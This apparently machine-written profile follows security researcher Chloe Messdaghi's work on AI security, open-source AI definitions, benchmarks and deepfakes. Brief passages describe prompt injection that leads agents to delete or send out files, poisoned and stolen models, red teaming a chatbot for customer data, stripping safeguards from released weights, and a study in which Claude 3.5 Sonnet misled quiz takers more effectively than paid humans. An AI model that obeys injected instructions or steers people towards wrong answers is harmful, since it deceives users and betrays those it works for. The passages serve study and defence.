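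The more useful part of the 2026 report concerns AI agents, which can browse the web, run code and use other software. Respondents linked one in eight reported breaches to agents. Janus, the researcher, explained that once a model can act, prompt injection is "no longer just a model flaw". A malicious web page may cause a chatbot to give a bad answer, but it may cause an agent to delete files or send them to a stranger. This argument is based on how agents work and doesn't depend on the survey. HiddenLayer now also publishes quarterly updates, beginning with its *AI Threat Landscape Report April-June Quarterly Update* (2026), because it says the threats change too quickly for an annual report.

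In the same survey, 53% of respondents admitted withholding reports of breaches because they feared a backlash. If companies hide breaches, public records will undercount them, and surveys will remain one of the few sources of figures. That makes it more important for survey organisers to publish their definition of a breach and explain how they chose respondents.

### The guide for CISOs

In July 2024 HiddenLayer began publishing a guide for CISOs in weekly instalments. The complete version, *Securing Your AI*, has 18 steps in four parts, on finding out what AI an organisation has, governing it, strengthening it and auditing it. Each part lists the colleagues the CISO should involve, such as data scientists and lawyers.

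In the second step, the organisation takes an inventory of every AI application and every product with AI features, recording what each is for, where it came from and whether it is still in use. It then makes a separate list of models from public repositories and checks that nobody has tampered with them. This would bring the insurer's letter-sorting model to the security team's attention, perhaps for the first time.

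The third step is a risk assessment. The team lists what could go wrong with each system, estimates how likely each problem is and how much damage it would do, and deals with the likely and damaging ones first. It also weighs the system's benefits against the cost of protecting it. Likelihood is hard to estimate because few organisations have much experience of attacks on AI. The guide includes OWASP's ratings of ten types of attack, which are a reasonable start but don't measure how attractive a particular insurer is to attackers.

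The seventeenth step is AI red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The guide distinguishes this from a vulnerability assessment, which scans for known flaws without exploiting them, and from a penetration test, which focuses on particular components. Red teaming is broader and also tests whether defenders notice the attack and respond. For the insurer, a team might try to extract customers' details from a chatbot while colleagues check whether the attempt sets off any alarms.

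The guide recommends such exercises every quarter, but this step is mostly about training staff, and it advises organisations without experts to hire outsiders "such as HiddenLayer". Testing the model itself is covered earlier, in step 8. The work is needed, since only 16% of respondents in the company's 2025 survey had red-teamed their models. But HiddenLayer sells this service, so a CISO has good reason to confirm the advice with someone who doesn't stand to win the contract.

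It is unclear whether Messdaghi contributed to the guide. Pearcy (2024) is credited with the first online instalment, *Securing Your AI*, and Malcolm Harkins, HiddenLayer's chief security and trust officer, wrote the foreword to the complete version. The podcast Resilient Cyber interviewed Messdaghi about the guide, probably in July, since the show notes describe the guide as a two-part series. The notes credit it to HiddenLayer as a whole. They list questions on AI red teaming, how organisations can begin with AI governance, and the differences between American and European regulation, but don't include her answers. The interview is good evidence that she was presenting the guide to the public, but not that she wrote it.

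### Remarks at Black Hat, August 2024

*Black Hat USA 2024 notes*, an article in The Mainstream with the phrase "may soon turn lethal" in its headline, reports Messdaghi's statement that attacks on AI could kill people. The article appears to be a reworded copy of another outlet's report, so its quotations may not be Messdaghi's exact words. It gives the same statistic twice in slightly different words and repeats a passage about criminals almost exactly.

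Messdaghi's quoted remarks were more cautious than the headline. She said someone could "theoretically" gain access to another party's model, such as one that steers drones, and that this might be frightening and even deadly. She did not mention any case of this happening, and nothing in the quotation supports the headline's word "soon".

Her reasoning also skips a step, because stealing a copy of a drone's model does not give the thief control of the drone. The thief would still have to alter the model before the operator installs it, or use the copy to find inputs that fool the real one. Both are possible in principle, but the danger depends on things she did not discuss, such as whether a person must approve the drone's actions and how the operator checks new software.

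According to the article, Messdaghi also thinks that finance, health care and defence have the most to lose. The article's example is an attack on loan approvals, which is less frightening but probably more realistic. If someone corrupts a bank's model so that it rejects certain applicants, each rejection will look like an ordinary decision, and the bank may not notice until it compares a large number of them.

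Messdaghi told the conference that defenders were playing "a little game of catch-up", and gave the example of a security chief who did not know the company was using nearly two thousand versions of AI models. The example may be real, though the number is close to the average of 1,689 in HiddenLayer's survey. She proposed much the same first steps as the guide: find out where the organisation uses AI, train a red team, watch for changes in the models' output, and get data scientists, engineers and security staff to talk to one another.

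SiliconANGLE's *Defense leads in race to secure AI* (2024) reported a prevailing view among analysts and executives at the conference that AI had not yet opened "a massive security hole", although the first flaws suggested trouble ahead. That view is hard to reconcile with the 77% figure if most of those breaches were serious. It does not contradict Messdaghi's forecast that attacks on AI would rise sharply as more companies came to depend on it.

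## Independent advice and views on AI governance since 2025

Messdaghi left HiddenLayer between August 2024 and August 2025, probably before the spring. The last dated evidence of her in the job is from the Las Vegas conferences of August 2024. By 26 August 2025, the date on an Information Security Buzz article that quotes her, she was founder and principal adviser of Thornbridge Advisory. A notice from March or April 2025 for an episode of the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cyber Pulse Podcast* describes her work with companies, governments and NGOs but names no employer. Companies usually want their names in such notices, so she had probably left by then. An undated *Infosecurity Magazine* profile still lists the HiddenLayer job, but it is most likely out of date.

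### SustainCyber and Thornbridge Advisory

ISC2's undated speaker page names SustainCyber as Messdaghi's firm but lists no services, clients or colleagues, so it is unclear what the firm sells. The name fits her earlier consulting on environmental and social matters, and the *Infosecurity Magazine* profile also describes her as a sustainability expert, but the ISC2 biography is about responsible AI.

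Almost the same biography appears on Information Security Buzz's *Expert Panel* page, with Thornbridge in place of SustainCyber. She may have renamed the business, closed one firm and opened another, or run both at once.

Messdaghi's public commentary since mid-2025 includes contributions to ten articles listed on Information Security Buzz's *Expert Panel Chloe Messdaghi*, on subjects from social media to cyber risk in the boardroom. Kirsten Doyle, the site's news editor, gathers comments from several specialists for each article. The newest, about AI in software development, is listed above one dated 26 May 2026, so Messdaghi was evidently still contributing that summer. She also had an O'Reilly event on secure code on 7 October 2025. Many independent consultants find clients through such commentary, but it isn't evidence of the work she does for clients.

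### The claims of policy advice

Both biographies credit Messdaghi with having "contributed to key legislation" and with guiding government bodies, "even the White House", on AI and cybersecurity. Neither names a bill, a meeting or a year. The podcast notice repeats the claim in similar words. All three probably come from a single text that Messdaghi supplied.

In early 2025 the White House asked the public for comments on its planned AI strategy and received more than 10,000. Anyone who sent one could truthfully claim to have advised the White House. It would mean much more if an official had sought out Messdaghi, or if a congressional aide had asked her to help draft a clause.

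The claim could be true even if outsiders can't confirm it, because private meetings often leave no public record, though written comments and testimony usually do. Legal protection for ethical hackers would be an obvious subject, given her years of campaigning. She could settle much of the matter by naming a bill, which is rarely confidential. For now, the claim is weak evidence that she had contact with policymakers and no evidence that she influenced them.

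### AI safety and AI security

In December 2025 Messdaghi told Information Security Buzz that industry and policymakers had shifted their attention that year from AI safety to AI security. She used "security" to mean protecting models, monitoring access and preventing leaks. Her examples of safety work were evaluation, transparency, preventing misuse and safeguards for the whole system. She thought the shift might leave gaps because some risks involve both fields.

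An insurer's chatbot could wrongly tell a customer that her policy covers flood damage even if every security control worked and nobody had stolen the model, poisoned its data or given it a hidden instruction. The insurer would also need to test the chatbot's answers, tell customers how far to trust them, and send difficult questions to a person. Overreliance on AI, one of the risks Messdaghi named, was also among the topics of the Cyber Pulse episode that spring.

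Messdaghi offered no evidence for the shift, though there is some. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that June. The work may not have changed with the names, and the British institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities. Messdaghi's point about the gaps is sound whether or not attention shifted. Her view of the subject is also broader than her job at HiddenLayer required.

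In the same comments, she predicted that after two years of rapid releases, buyers would start to demand measurable improvements from AI security products. Such demands would be welcome because HiddenLayer's own surveys used the word "breach" loosely.

### What counts as open-source AI

Messdaghi holds that an AI model is open source only if its training data, evaluation data, source code, architecture and weights are all available. Most models that companies advertise as open don't meet this definition, usually because the training data is missing.

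The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, test it as often as they like and retrain it for a new purpose. The developer cannot quietly change that copy later, so other people can repeat the tests. The architecture is the plan for how the numbers fit together, and without it the weights are useless. The training code lets an outsider look for mistakes in how the developer filtered the data or rewarded the model. With the evaluation data, an outsider can rerun the developer's tests and check the published scores.

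Access to the training data allows checks that are otherwise difficult or impossible. An outsider can search it for private records, copyrighted books or examples that an attacker planted, and can see which languages or groups of people it barely covers.

Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good example of a model released with its weights but without its training data. Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download the weights. Meta also published a long technical paper on the architecture and training process. According to the paper, the model learned from about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly half of them general knowledge and a quarter mathematics and reasoning.

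Suppose a model like this answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly on a public test, a score of 80%. If it had memorised the answers to 200 of them from its training data, it got only 600 of the other 800 right, or 75%. An outsider with the training data could search it for the questions and correct the score. An outsider with only the weights could write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls, which is a reasonable substitute, though slower and less exact. There is no good substitute for the training data when checking whether it was poisoned, because a poisoned model can pass every ordinary test.

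The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, on terms that let anyone use, study, change and share them. Developers don't have to release the training data, but they must describe all of it, including any they can't share, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. They must also list where to get the data that is public or for sale.

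Llama 3.1 also fails this definition, because Meta's description of the data is too general and its licence required the largest companies to ask permission. The two rules give different results for a narrower group of models. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' notes, publishes the code and weights, and describes the notes carefully, the model could be open under the Initiative's rule, but Messdaghi's would also require the hospital to publish the notes.

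Privacy is therefore the best argument for the looser rule. A strict rule would exclude nearly all medical models, even those whose developers were candid, and might tempt some developers to release records they should protect. Copyright is another difficulty, because a developer may have a legal right to train on a text but not to distribute copies of it. For example, the nonprofit EleutherAI published the training data for its Pythia family of models. The data included a large collection of pirated books, and in 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got the site hosting the collection to remove it. The models did not change, but under Messdaghi's rule they arguably stopped being open source that day.

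Few models would meet this standard, either. When the Initiative tested its own, looser definition, it named only five models that passed. But a standard that few products meet can still be useful, and the Allen Institute for AI has shown with its OLMo models that a developer can release the data along with everything else.

The argument from reproducibility is that a description of training data can't replace the data. Two teams that follow the same description will collect different texts and train different models, and neither can be sure of reproducing a fault in the original. Developers also can't describe problems they haven't noticed. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of pictures that developers had used to train image generators. He could find them because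 the collection was open, and a written summary was unlikely to mention them. But that openness had also let anyone download the images, so the case is also an argument against publishing everything.

Messdaghi's list is more useful as a guide to what outsiders can verify than as a rule for who may use the term "open source". A hospital could give auditors supervised access to its notes, which would address much of the concern about hidden faults without exposing patients' information. However, the label has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of many open-source models from some paperwork. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the architecture, but they need not publish the training data. By Messdaghi's standard, the exemption therefore covers models that outsiders can only partly check.

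Her definition also leaves out the risk of releasing a model's weights, which a security specialist might be expected to raise. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards with further training, and the developer can't recall the copies. That may be a reason not to release some models at all, but it doesn't affect what "open" should mean.

### How people and AI affect each other

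Most of Messdaghi's posts in 2025 share other people's papers, which does not mean she agrees with them. She stated her own view in two cases. In one, she said that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, miss how people and AI interact. She was commenting on *Reality Check* (2025), a position paper by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues that argues for a new way of evaluating AI but reports no experiment.

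A typical benchmark asks a model a question and scores the answer. Schwartz and colleagues accept that this can measure whether an answer is accurate or offensive, but they want to know what happens after people have used a system for some time, including changes in their habits and jobs. They call for tests with real users in realistic settings.

If a model that advises doctors is right 90% of the time, doctors who check its advice carefully may catch most of its errors. Doctors who come to trust it and stop checking may do worse than before on the cases it gets wrong. The model's benchmark score is the same either way. Messdaghi is right about this gap between benchmark scores and real-world use, but tests with people are slow and expensive, and a developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive. Benchmarks will remain useful for comparing models quickly, as long as buyers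 don't treat the scores as forecasts of what will happen in their own offices.

She also said that AI's powers of persuasion call for urgent ethical and regulatory action, in response to *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues. In their experiment, people took an online quiz while chatting with a partner who tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which could be right or wrong. The partner was either a person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model succeeded more often than the human partners, whether the answer it argued for was right or wrong. Quiz takers earned more when the model steered them towards right answers and less when it misled them.

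The bonuses made the contest fairer by giving the model's human opponents a reason to try. But quiz takers seldom care much about a trivia answer, and may give it up more easily than a political opinion or their savings. The experiment is good evidence that a model can mislead people about facts they are unsure of, but weaker evidence about elections. Schoenegger and colleagues stressed the urgency of governing such systems, so Messdaghi's call adds little to theirs. It is also unclear which rule would help. A general limit on persuasion would stop a model from talking someone out of a mistake. A rule that people must be told they are talking to a machine would be easier to write, but they may find it just as convincing once they know.

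In the December 2025 predictions, she warned that deepfakes, or convincing fake voices and videos, were becoming easier to aim at executives and other staff. She recommended "phishing-resistant" multi-factor authentication, which means a second proof of identity that a fake website can't pass on to the real one. A passkey, for example, works only at the genuine site's address, so an employee deceived by a fake call can't give it away by typing it into the wrong page.

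She returned to the subject in May 2026, when Information Security Buzz asked its panel whether passwords were obsolete. She replied that passwords "were never the problem" and blamed designers for expecting people to behave like machines. She gave the example of an attacker who sends 40 login requests to someone's phone until the person taps "approve" to make them stop, which she called "a design failure". Designers can prevent this by having the phone ask for a number that appears only on the login screen, so that a tap alone doesn't let the attacker in.

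But her opening line overstates the case. Dimitris Georgiou, a security chief on the same panel, pointed out that removing passwords also removes attacks that guess them or reuse stolen ones, and called this "an objective win". Messdaghi's stronger point was that attackers then target the device or the session, the period after login when a website still trusts the user. She wanted systems to keep checking behaviour throughout the session. Such checks could catch someone who has taken it over, but they would also require employers to watch their staff more closely, a drawback she did not discuss.
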